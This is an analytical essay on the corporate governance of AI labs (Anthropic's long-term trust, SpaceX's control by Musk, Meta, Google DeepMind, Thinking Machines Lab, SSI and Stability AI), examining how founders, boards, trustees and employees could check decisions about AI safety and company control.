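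Some evidence suggests that investors do not suffer from arrangements of this kind. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can insist on extra votes only when their companies are very promising, so those companies may have done well for other reasons. Share prices are also weak evidence of whether founders have been good stewards of a public mission.

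The main weakness in Anthropic's case is that the proposed stewards include the managers whom the board must supervise. These managers also have large financial interests. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each founder's holding was worth nearly $18 billion. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens the financial motive, but each would still keep shares worth more than $3.5 billion.

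Anthropic's founders have divided control among seven people and let a trust appoint the majority of the board, which addresses most of Brockman and Sutskever's objection to Elon Musk's terms in 2017. But the seven have not set a date for giving up their votes. If three of them choose to stay in the group for 30 years, they keep their majority of the general vote for that long.

Anthropic's board is better able to dismiss a chief executive than a board under ordinary founder control. The founders could not use their 50.1% to replace the trust's directors after such a dismissal, as Eldon Klaassen tried to do with directors at his company, because only the trust can remove them. Four directors loyal to the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders could only keep him on the board. This would require all four of the trust's seats to be filled and a designated director who agreed with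 the other three.

### Doubts about the trustees

The case for the trust depends on its four members; the fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was previously a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

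Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had less than six months' experience when the company listed. Turnover has been fairly high. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, left as the jurist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar arrived, and Cuéllar had left by October. New trustees probably depend heavily on the company to explain its technology and its problems, a difficulty that outside directors also face.

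The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Founders and investors have no part in the selection, at least under the published rules, and the trustees have no shares to protect. But a trustee who wants to confront the company needs the other trustees' votes to serve another term. According to Anthropic, Robinson warmly praised its leaders when he left. A departing trustee would usually be polite in a company announcement, so his praise is not much evidence that the trust is too friendly to the company, but it doesn't show the opposite either.

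Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, yet none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Stubbs comes closest to having technical experience, since he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

One reasonable reply is that trustees choose directors and do not evaluate models, so they need good judgement about people more than technical skill. But trustees who know little about AI safety will find it harder to tell which candidates know a lot about it. The trust's three directors are experienced business leaders, and none is an AI safety specialist. The vacant seat gave the trust an opportunity to appoint one.

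A more basic problem is that, as of early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. loops noted that the trust agreement might contain further rules on how trustees are chosen, and that the voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in a certain way. Either could make the trust much less independent than it seems. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the trust opaque. loops thought Anthropic might publish the documents as part of the listing, but saw no good reason to wait.

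Other critics worry that guardians of a mission could have too much power. Fortune (2026) spoke to the law professor Jesse Fried about the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its parent company, Unilever, had agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission and could not easily remove the directors, who in Fried's words "could do whatever they wanted". Seven US states eventually sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed that nobody would copy it.

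Anthropic's trust can at least replace a reckless director. It is less clear who, besides the other trustees, could replace reckless trustees. The employees' vote over the designated director may be a sensible compromise, since it stops four or five unelected people from having unconditional control of a board majority. It would be easier to judge if Anthropic explained which seat is the designated one and why employees should have the final say on it.

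### A structure that has not faced a conflict

No open conflict between the trust, the founders and the directors has tested these arrangements. Kreps's departure does not appear to have involved a dispute, and the trust is not known to have removed a director or been refused by the nominating committee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Stokel-Walker asks who could say no if Anthropic's mission and its profits conflicted.

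If investors want something that the founders oppose, the founders can outvote them. If the trust's directors want to delay a model and the founders do not, the outcome could depend on Razavi's vote or on whether the trust has filled its fourth seat. The trust has the stronger legal position in a long dispute because it can replace its directors, but with a seat empty it could easily lose a decision that the board has to make within a week.

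Financial pressure might also determine the outcome, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion and thinks it will need more. A board that held back a valuable model would have to consider how the company would pay those bills. He also thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. That may be normal in a document written to attract investors, but it leaves the trust's directors little to cite if they ever ask shareholders to accept a large loss.

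Employees could again have more influence than their formal votes give them. Their Class E shares may determine who fills one board seat, while the threat of a mass departure could affect any decision. Anthropic's staff might be more willing than OpenAI's were in 2023 to support directors against the chief executive, at least if the directors acted on safety grounds, because many joined Anthropic for its concern about safety. But they would also own shares in a listed company, and the share price could fall the day the directors acted.

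## SpaceX, Meta and Google DeepMind: boards under a controlling owner

SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, and Meta each have a founder with enough votes to replace the whole board. Anthropic's seven founders, by contrast, hold just over half of the general vote but cannot remove the directors appointed by the company's trust. Google DeepMind's leaders answer to Google, which never gave the lab the independent structure its founders wanted. Independent directors under a controlling owner can ask questions, negotiate and resign, but they can rarely force a decision on someone who can replace them.

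### Why SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk

SpaceX moved into AI in February 2026 by buying xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had bought the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June 2026 stock market listing, treats both purchases as deals between companies under common control, because Musk controlled all three. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

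The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Musk owns almost 92% of them. After the listing he had about 82% of all votes and about 46% of the shares. These figures include 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can vote before he meets the performance conditions for keeping them. Without those shares he would still have about 78% of the votes.

Any majority owner can elect the directors. SpaceX's charter gives Musk two further protections:

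- Class B shareholders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight.
- Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, as chairman or as chief executive.

The directors of SpaceX, a Texas company, therefore cannot remove Musk from any of these posts. Boards at other founder-controlled companies usually keep the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, as the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out, though the founder could then retaliate. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which fund overseers complained that, "as a mathematical matter", Musk can be fired only if he votes against himself.

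The rule on electing directors would matter most if Musk sold shares. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that Class B shareholders keep their rights under it as long as a single Class B share exists. Class B shares normally become Class A shares when sold, and people other than Musk hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept theirs, Musk could sell all but slightly more than 477 million of his own and still hold a majority of Class B. He would then own less than 4% of the company and cast about 22% of the general vote. He could lose control of three board seats, but he would still choose the other five and could not lose his job without his consent.

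### SpaceX's outside directors

SpaceX's prospectus lists eight directors. Roelof Botha joined the board days after the IPO, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia's Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). Donald Harrison resigned in the autumn.

| Director | Work and ties to Musk's companies | Does SpaceX call the director independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive and chairman | No |
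| Gwynne Shotwell | President of SpaceX | No |
| Antonio Gracias | Runs the investment firm Valor, whose funds hold 6.7% of the Class A shares; former Tesla director; sits on the boards of Neuralink and The Boring Company | No |
| Luke Nosek | Venture investor; a co-founder of PayPal, as Musk was | Yes |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Venture investor; Tesla director | Yes |
| Steve Jurvetson | Venture investor; Tesla director until 2020 | Yes |
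| Randy Glein | Venture investor; observer on SpaceX's board from 2009 until he became a director in 2026 | Yes |
| Donald Harrison (resigned) | Google executive | Yes |
| Roelof Botha | Partner at the venture firm Sequoia; PayPal's finance chief when Musk ran it | Yes |

As a controlled company, SpaceX does not need a majority of independent directors, but it has one. Nasdaq's fixed tests for independence do not cover a seat on Tesla's board or a past job under Musk, so the other directors decide whether those ties compromise a director's independence. All of these directors joined after Musk became chairman and chief executive in 2002.

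Harrison probably depended on Musk less than most of the others, but his employer, Google, competes with SpaceX in AI. The board considered Google's business with SpaceX and found that the payments were within Nasdaq's 5% limit. That limit would not stop a competitor's executive from hearing SpaceX's plans for its models. Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026) reports that he left without disagreement with the company.

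Some of the directors know rockets and satellites well from long service, but most of SpaceX's capital spending now goes to AI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at $12.7 billion in 2025, about 61% of the company's total, and at $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about 76%. The AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

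SpaceX planned only two board committees at its listing, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, although the directors may create others. The full board oversees the most significant risks, and managers assess them and put controls in place. So no committee was mainly responsible for questioning staff about the safety of a Grok model, which Zico Kolter's committee can do at OpenAI. The audit committee oversees legal compliance, so it might consider a breach of AI regulation. None of the outside directors' biographies describes a career in AI research, though Nosek sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought the lab.

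Gracias serves on the pay and nominating committee with Ehrenpreis and Nosek, even though SpaceX does not class him as independent. A controlled company can appoint non-independent directors to such a committee. He probably makes little difference to nominations, since Musk can elect or reject anyone the committee proposes.

### How xAI's co-founders left

Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, mostly researchers from other leading labs. Most had left by spring 2026. Igor Babuschkin announced in August 2025 that he was leaving to start an investment firm. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within days of each other in February 2026, just after SpaceX bought the company. Musk said that month that reorganising xAI had meant parting with some people.

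There is no public sign that a board decided on any of these departures or looked into the reasons. Musk was xAI's chief executive and one of its directors until the sale to SpaceX. SpaceX's prospectus doesn't list any of the eleven as an executive or director.

OpenAI's founders could not form a company in 2017 because they disagreed about Musk's control. At xAI, he could lose nearly the whole founding team without losing a vote or facing a deadlock. A controlling founder makes a company harder to paralyse, but a co-founder who believes the chief executive is making a serious mistake can do little except complain or leave. Ilya Sutskever could take his evidence to three outside directors who, with his support, had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman, whereas an xAI researcher could only take evidence to SpaceX directors who cannot dismiss Musk.

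### What independent directors can do in a merger with Tesla

SpaceX's independent directors have more influence over deals in which Musk has a conflict of interest. In the autumn of 2026 he called a merger of SpaceX and Tesla a "good idea". According to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*, SpaceX then confirmed that its board had formed a special committee to evaluate a merger. Tesla also formed one. TMTPost's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*, citing people familiar with the talks, names Botha and Glein for SpaceX and Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla.

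Musk owns a much larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla. *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) puts his stake in Tesla at 13%, with a pay package that could raise it to about 25%. If SpaceX bought Tesla for $10 billion less than it was worth, Musk would gain about $4.6 billion through his 46% of SpaceX and lose about $1.3 billion through his 13% of Tesla. On those figures, he would benefit if SpaceX underpaid, so Tesla's other shareholders have more reason to worry about the price than SpaceX's do.

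Tesla's committee also has the stronger bargaining position. Any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026), and Musk holds far fewer. Denholm and her colleagues can credibly threaten to recommend a vote against a bad offer. Botha and Glein can also refuse to recommend a bad deal, but Musk has enough votes to remove either of them from SpaceX's board. He might hesitate to do so during negotiations, since it would give shareholders an obvious reason to sue.

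Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed on merger terms by early December 2026. SpaceX's committee had made no decision when it last reported, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). If the two committees negotiate a price that Musk dislikes, or reject the merger, that would be good evidence that independent directors can constrain a controlling owner, at least on a single transaction. Decisions about training and releasing models are harder to hand to a special committee, because managers make them continually and Musk has no formal conflict of interest in most of them.

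### Meta's independent majority

Mark Zuckerberg has been Meta's chief executive since 2004 and its chairman since 2012, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting*. He controls more than 61% of the votes with about 14% of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal that PRI, an international network of investors, published in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

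Meta's board looks much more independent than SpaceX's. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* reports that nearly all of Meta's directors are independent, as are all members of its committees, including one for risk and strategy. A lead independent director works alongside Zuckerberg, and the independent directors meet regularly without management. Those directors include Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship, and Tony Xu, who co-founded the delivery company DoorDash.

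These directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace them and get his job back, provided he acted quickly. Eldon Klaassen, the majority shareholder of Allegro Development, lost his case in the Delaware courts because he waited too long to challenge his dismissal as chief executive.

Shareholder votes show how far the independent directors' position depends on him. At the annual meeting in May 2026, holders of 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part, according to a filing by Meta (2026). Class B shares carry ten votes each, so they accounted for about 3,423 million of 5,181 million votes, or 66%. *Meta AGM Results* lists the overall results. If every Class B vote followed the board's recommendations and all the shares present voted, the Class A shareholders must have voted roughly as follows:

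| Question | Votes in favour, all shares | Estimated votes in favour, Class A only |
|---|---|---|
| End the unequal voting rights | 26.5% | 78% |
| Publish results for each class of shares | 20.1% | 59% |
| Add oversight of how Meta uses data for AI | 10.2% | 30% |
| Re-elect the director John Elkann | 82.7% | 49% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg | 93.6% | 81% |

The estimates could be off by several percentage points, because some shares present may not have voted on every question. Still, it is fairly clear that a large majority of ordinary shareholders wanted equal votes and that about half opposed Elkann, who comfortably kept his seat. With Zuckerberg's support, an independent director at Meta can stay on the board even after losing the confidence of most outside investors.

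By contrast, the proposal on AI data oversight would have failed even if Class B shares had carried no votes, so Zuckerberg's control did not decide the result. It is one of the few questions about AI on which Meta's board has had to take a public position. According to Quartr, the board recommended voting against every shareholder proposal, including this one. Another proposal would have required an assessment of how Meta's chatbots affect data protection, according to Boardroom Alpha.

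The directors may have had sensible reasons, since shareholder proposals are often badly drafted or duplicate existing work. Most outside shareholders apparently agreed with them on AI data. But on voting rights, the independent directors sided with Zuckerberg against probably more than three-quarters of the other votes. That doesn't prove they acted out of loyalty, but on this kind of question outside investors would most want directors whom Zuckerberg could not remove.

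### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. The sale gave them money and computing power, but they lost control of the company and tried to negotiate some of it back. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that the founders had tried to isolate the lab from corporate interference. For several years, Hassabis tried to separate DeepMind from Google or at least to gain the freedom to run it independently.

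One of DeepMind's early safeguards was an ethics board. The Verge reported in 2021 that the board's membership and powers had never been clear to the public. The Verge also cited a 2019 report in The Economist that the board would own any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created.

The founders wanted more than an ethics board, and a separate board of directors could have given them more. How much more would have depended on how the seats were divided and who could remove directors. If the founders, Google and outsiders had each held three of nine seats, Google would have needed the votes of two outsiders to dismiss Hassabis if all the founders objected, and the founders would have needed two to reject a project that Google wanted. The outsiders would have decided most disputes, much like the independent directors in the start-ups that Ewens and Malenko studied.

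But if Google had kept an owner's usual right to replace all nine directors, it could have ended this arrangement whenever it lost an important vote. To be secure, the founders needed Google to give up some of its rights over a company it had bought and was still funding. This may be why they sought a different legal structure instead of only asking for board seats.

In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that negotiations for a more autonomous structure were over, according to Fudzilla. A DeepMind spokesperson gave The Verge no specific reason, saying only that the lab had explored different structures over the years to support its research. Google probably saw little to gain. It would have kept funding the lab while giving others the power to withhold results that were becoming important to Google's own products. The founders had no votes, so their only leverage was the threat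 of leaving. Suleyman had already moved from DeepMind to a job at Google.

Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board consisting mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge identifies it as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, and Suleyman was a member. Members of such a council may know a great deal about technology but be unable to resist the company's chief executive, because they work for him. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the same weakness, but the Foundation's safety committee provides a further check.

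*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes a more recent consequence. It covers the resignation of Alex Turner, who says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. Someone must have the authority and the will to enforce such a condition years later, and an independent board could have filled that role.

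### Who runs Google DeepMind now

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became the lab's chairman, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. He chairs a unit inside Google, not a company board with the power to dismiss managers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the lab, had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and some employees saw the change as a further loss of independence.

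Fortune (2026) quotes an engineer who said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Both accounts may be true, since a lab can have considerable research freedom while its owner decides who leads it and can later withdraw that freedom.

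Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the only board of directors with final authority over Google DeepMind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on it and together hold roughly half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind's researchers are two steps away from any outside director. Alphabet's directors also oversee a search engine, an advertising business and a cloud computing business, so they probably hear about a particular model only if Google's executives think they should.

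### What directors know and what leaving achieves

At all three companies, outside directors depend on information from executives they cannot easily replace. Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards implies that this weakness might lead executives to tell them more. Musk can tell SpaceX's directors about a problem with Grok without risking his job, so they might learn more than OpenAI's directors did in 2023 but be able to do less about it. This is only the model's prediction, and a founder who sees no use for the directors' advice could just as well tell them nothing.

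Meta's committees give its independent directors a better way to get information than SpaceX's two do, because a committee can call for reports on a subject before anyone proposes a decision. At Google, employees know the most about DeepMind's models, and none of the arrangements that became public after 2021 gave outsiders a regular right to question those employees.

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can sell their shares, which may lower the price but does not change the board. When SpaceX offered about $75 billion of new shares at its listing, investors as a group could have refused to buy and demanded better terms, but enough of them evidently accepted Musk's. Meta needs outside investors less than SpaceX does, since it earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr.

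Researchers have more bargaining power because they are harder to replace. Fortune reports that John Jumper and two other veterans of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several colleagues left in August to start their own company. Google will invest in it, so it keeps a financial interest in their work. But researchers who leave one at a time put much less pressure on an owner than OpenAI's staff did when nearly all of them threatened to leave together. xAI's other founders left over about two years, and none of the departures threatened Musk's position.

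An independent director can also resign and explain why, which can alert shareholders, journalists and regulators to a problem that the board could not fix. This may be the strongest action SpaceX's outside directors can take on a question of AI safety. But each director can do this only once, and the owner can then choose a more agreeable replacement.

### The case for a founder who cannot be dismissed

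Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company resist investors who want quick profits. For example, ordinary shareholders might have stopped SpaceX's AI business, which lost twice its revenue, even if it had a good chance of becoming valuable ten years later. A founder with secure voting control could also hold back a dangerous model for months while competitors released theirs.

Investors increasingly accept such terms. According to Jay Ritter's figures, cited by Lichtenberg, 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The increase may reflect founders' bargaining power more than investors' belief in the argument. Research on start-ups suggests that founder control can also lower a company's value.

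Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that the argument depends on how closely the chief executive's aims match the shareholders'. In the earlier example of a delayed product launch, shareholders would lose 5 on average if the board could never overrule the chief executive, hardly more than the 4.9 they lost with a friendly board. But that chief executive wanted to launch only one month too early. The loss would rise to 11 if the difference were two months and to 21 if it were three.

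Giving a founder secure control is therefore fairly safe as long as the founder wants nearly the same thing as everyone else affected. For an AI company that includes the public, whose interest in safety an ordinary shareholder vote would not protect either. But if the founder's aims change or were misjudged at the start, nobody can correct the arrangement. The same votes that let a founder delay a release out of caution, against investors' wishes, also let the founder go ahead with a reckless one over the directors' objections.

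Hassabis is perhaps the best example for the argument's supporters. Many people inside Google considered him a good steward of its AI ambitions, according to Axios, but he had sold the votes that could have secured his position. If he had kept control of DeepMind, he might have been able to enforce the conditions he wanted on military use, but he would also have needed to find money for computing power elsewhere.

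In early 2024, Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes before making it a leader in AI and robotics, which he described as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned." At SpaceX he has more than three times that share of the votes, and under the company's charter, nobody else can remove him.

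## Thinking Machines Lab and other young labs: when co-founders part

Mira Murati, the chief executive of the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly controls its board through her vote as a director, which outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. Elon Musk, by contrast, controls SpaceX's board through his shares. Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against Sam Altman in 2023, announced the company in February 2025. Contrary Research lists five co-founders besides her, all from OpenAI: John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Zoph, Tulloch and Metz left within a year of the announcement.

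### A vote that outweighs the rest of the board

The Information reported in spring 2025 that Murati would have as many board votes as all the other directors together, plus one. It cited documents for a planned $2 billion investment led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment on these terms for *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025). The company raised the money that July at a valuation of about $12 billion instead of the planned $10 billion, so other terms may have changed too.

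If there are n other directors with one vote each, Murati has n + 1 of the 2n + 1 votes, which is always a majority, so investors could not outvote her by adding directors. She would have three votes out of five on a board of three, and nine out of 17 on a board of nine.

This is much stronger than a casting vote. Where a charter gives one director extra votes, Delaware law counts votes instead of people, both for the majority and for the quorum. Suppose a board has five members and the other four all want to dismiss Murati. Under Delaware's default rules, the results would be:

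| Murati's votes | What Murati does | Votes present | Votes needed | Votes for dismissal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Votes no | 5 | 3 | 4 | Passes |
| 2 | Votes no | 6 | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| 5 | Votes no | 9 | 5 | 4 | Fails |
| 5 | Stays but abstains | 9 | 5 | 4 | Fails |
| 5 | Leaves the room | 4 | – | 4 | No quorum, so no valid vote |

Garfinkle points out that Murati might choose not to vote on some questions. That would help the others only if she also left the room and the company had set a lower quorum than the default.

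A board with this rule cannot deadlock. The other directors can still attend meetings, ask for information, object and resign. Murati could not bypass those meetings by signing decisions alone, because written consents must be unanimous. She would still owe the company a duty of loyalty, so shareholders could sue if she used her votes to enrich herself.

Shareholders might also replace Murati as a director. But according to Garfinkle, the founding team was to receive shares with 100 times the usual votes. If all other shares carry one vote, the team needs just under 1% of the shares to hold half the votes. Those votes would protect Murati from outside investors, but not from her co-founders unless she held or controlled enough of the votes herself.

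### Why investors might accept such terms

Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that he had been an investor for 25 years and had first seen such a rule only recently, in another deal. He thought it solved a real problem for founders, because investors gain board seats with each funding round. Ewens and Malenko's data on start-ups support his point about board seats.

Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained why an investor might agree. If Thinking Machines failed, a company such as Microsoft might buy it for its staff and pay roughly what the investors had put in. The investors would risk little for a chance to own part of the next Google. But Murati could refuse the sale, and the staff could join the larger company without one.

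Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures expected few investors to accept the rule because "it invalidates the core function of the board". He gave the example of deciding when to sell the company.

### The split of January 2026

By late 2025 some of Murati's colleagues wanted to sell. Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* describes the unhappiness of Zoph (the chief technology officer), Metz, and Sam Schoenholz (a leading researcher). The company was behind its competitors in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. Meta had discussed buying it, and the three men urged Murati to make a deal, but she had not. Zoph had been talking to Altman since October about returning to OpenAI. Tulloch had already left for Meta that autumn.

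On Monday 12 January, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz met Murati. According to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, they argued that Zoph should have more power over decisions. Murati asked why he had not been doing his job. On Wednesday she fired him and announced it at a staff meeting. Metz and Schoenholz resigned on the company's Slack during the meeting, which reportedly caught her off guard, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired all three.

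Murati told the meeting that she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for talking to competitors, The Information reported. Another report in The Information cited a person who said Murati had told staff the reason was "unethical conduct". Sources close to Thinking Machines told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, according to Gizmodo. The Independent reported that Murati had learned in mid-2025 of Zoph's relationship with a junior colleague, who did not report to him, and that he at first denied it. He took a break and returned that July to a technical job with fewer responsibilities.

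Zoph disputes this account. He told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving", and that it never cited performance or unethical conduct as the reason. He also said managers commonly return to technical work. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, told her staff he had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving. She wrote that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

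The two sides agree that Zoph was discussing a job at OpenAI before Murati fired him. The accusation that he gave confidential information to a competitor is a separate matter, and the public evidence for it comes from anonymous sources on one side. Both companies had reasons to present the matter as they did. OpenAI was hiring Zoph, and Murati had to explain to staff and investors why she had lost her chief technology officer.

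The board's role is unknown. Neither The Independent nor *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) mentions a vote or an investigation by the directors, or says whether Zoph or Metz had a board seat. Murati may not have needed the board, since many chief executives can dismiss other executives on their own. If the company's rules required a board decision, she could have made it alone under the reported terms.

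The voting rule probably mattered more to the proposed sale. In Delaware a merger needs the board's approval, so Murati could have refused Meta even if every other director wanted to accept. On an ordinary board, the unhappy co-founders could have tried to win over the investors' directors. An independent director with the deciding vote might also have investigated the accusations against Zoph or negotiated a compromise over his job, but at Thinking Machines an independent director could only have advised Murati.

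### What the departures cost

OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 when nearly all of them threatened to leave together. At Thinking Machines, by the time Infinity Compliance described the split, about a dozen of roughly 100 employees had moved to OpenAI or received offers from it. The company lost people it badly wanted to keep, but enough stayed for it to continue.

By May 2026, 13 of the 42 founding staff had left since the launch, according to Business Insider (2026), but the company had grown to more than 150 people. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a large model that the company trained from scratch and released in July. The company has also discussed raising at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That valuation is below the $50 billion it had wanted, but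 more than three times its valuation in July 2025. Garfinkle had expected investors to demand more ordinary board terms if the company performed poorly, but a $40 billion valuation would give them little reason to do so.

Zoph did not stay long at OpenAI either. He had been running its sales of AI to businesses, according to *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026).

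In June, Murati argued publicly that the AI industry has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). If the reported voting rule is in force, that criticism applies to her own board.

### Daniel Gross leaves Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) lost a co-founder with much less disruption. Ilya Sutskever started the company in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who became chief executive. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. When SSI refused, Meta hired Gross instead, according to Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors*.

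On 3 July 2025 Sutskever told staff and investors, in a message published by SSI (2025), that Gross's time at the company had been "winding down" and that he had left on 29 June. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president. The technical team continued to report to Sutskever, which probably made the change easier. Gross praised Sutskever and Levy as he left.

In his message, Sutskever thanked possible buyers for their interest and said that SSI would continue its work. He did not name the directors or mention a board decision, so it is unclear whether he could have blocked a sale alone. It is also unclear whether Gross wanted a sale. He may simply have preferred the job at Meta.

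Gross also had an interest in SSI through NFDG, the venture firm he ran with Nat Friedman, which invested in SSI's $1 billion funding round in 2024. CTech reports that Meta gained a stake in Gross's venture business when he left. If Gross sat on SSI's board, he would have had a serious conflict of interest once he and Meta began to discuss these arrangements, and the other directors would have needed to know when those discussions began.

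### Emad Mostaque resigns from Stability AI

Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned as chief executive in March 2024 after a falling-out with two of its investors, Coatue and Lightspeed (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024). He also gave up his seat on the board.

Mostaque wrote on X at the time that his shares gave him a majority of the votes and control of the board. If he was right, the investors could not have removed him, and he could have replaced any director who tried. He presented his resignation as his own choice, saying that power over AI was too concentrated.

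But a founder's votes cannot make investors provide more money. Kopytoff (2024) wrote that week that smaller AI companies would find it hard to compete with richer ones, and that some were under growing pressure to replace their leaders. Mostaque may have left because he saw that investors would no longer support him. The public does not know whether the other directors asked him to go, or what terms they discussed with him.

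### Whether a decisive vote makes co-founders leave

If one founder can decide every board vote, co-founders who disagree have nobody to appeal to and may leave earlier than if they had some chance of winning. Thinking Machines fits this explanation well. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had failed to get a sale, and all three were gone within two days of asking for more power for Zoph. Most of xAI's co-founders also left a company that one founder controlled.

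The other two cases are weaker support. SSI fits only if Sutskever had control and Gross disagreed with him, and neither is known. At Stability AI, the founder who said he had control was the one who left, and his dispute was with investors. His case suggests that a decisive vote protects a founder less against people who can withhold money than against people who can only argue.

Even at Thinking Machines, the board may have had little to do with the departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering enormous pay. The researcher also mentioned frustration about Thinking Machines' unclear product plans, although the lab had recently resolved some of that. Young labs also have trouble getting enough chips for research. Zoph and the others might have accepted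 OpenAI's offers even if their company had had an ordinary board.

Co-founders also leave organisations that none of them controls, as Musk left OpenAI in 2018. None of Anthropic's co-founders had quit by January 2026, however, according to Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, and at that time they had no special voting shares. This is consistent with the idea that shared power keeps founders together, but Anthropic was also growing fast, which gave its founders good reasons to stay regardless of how the board voted.

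Three cases are too few to establish the mechanism, especially since all three are well known because a prominent person left. A proper test would compare many start-ups with and without decisive founder votes, include those where every founder stayed, and account for pay and company performance.

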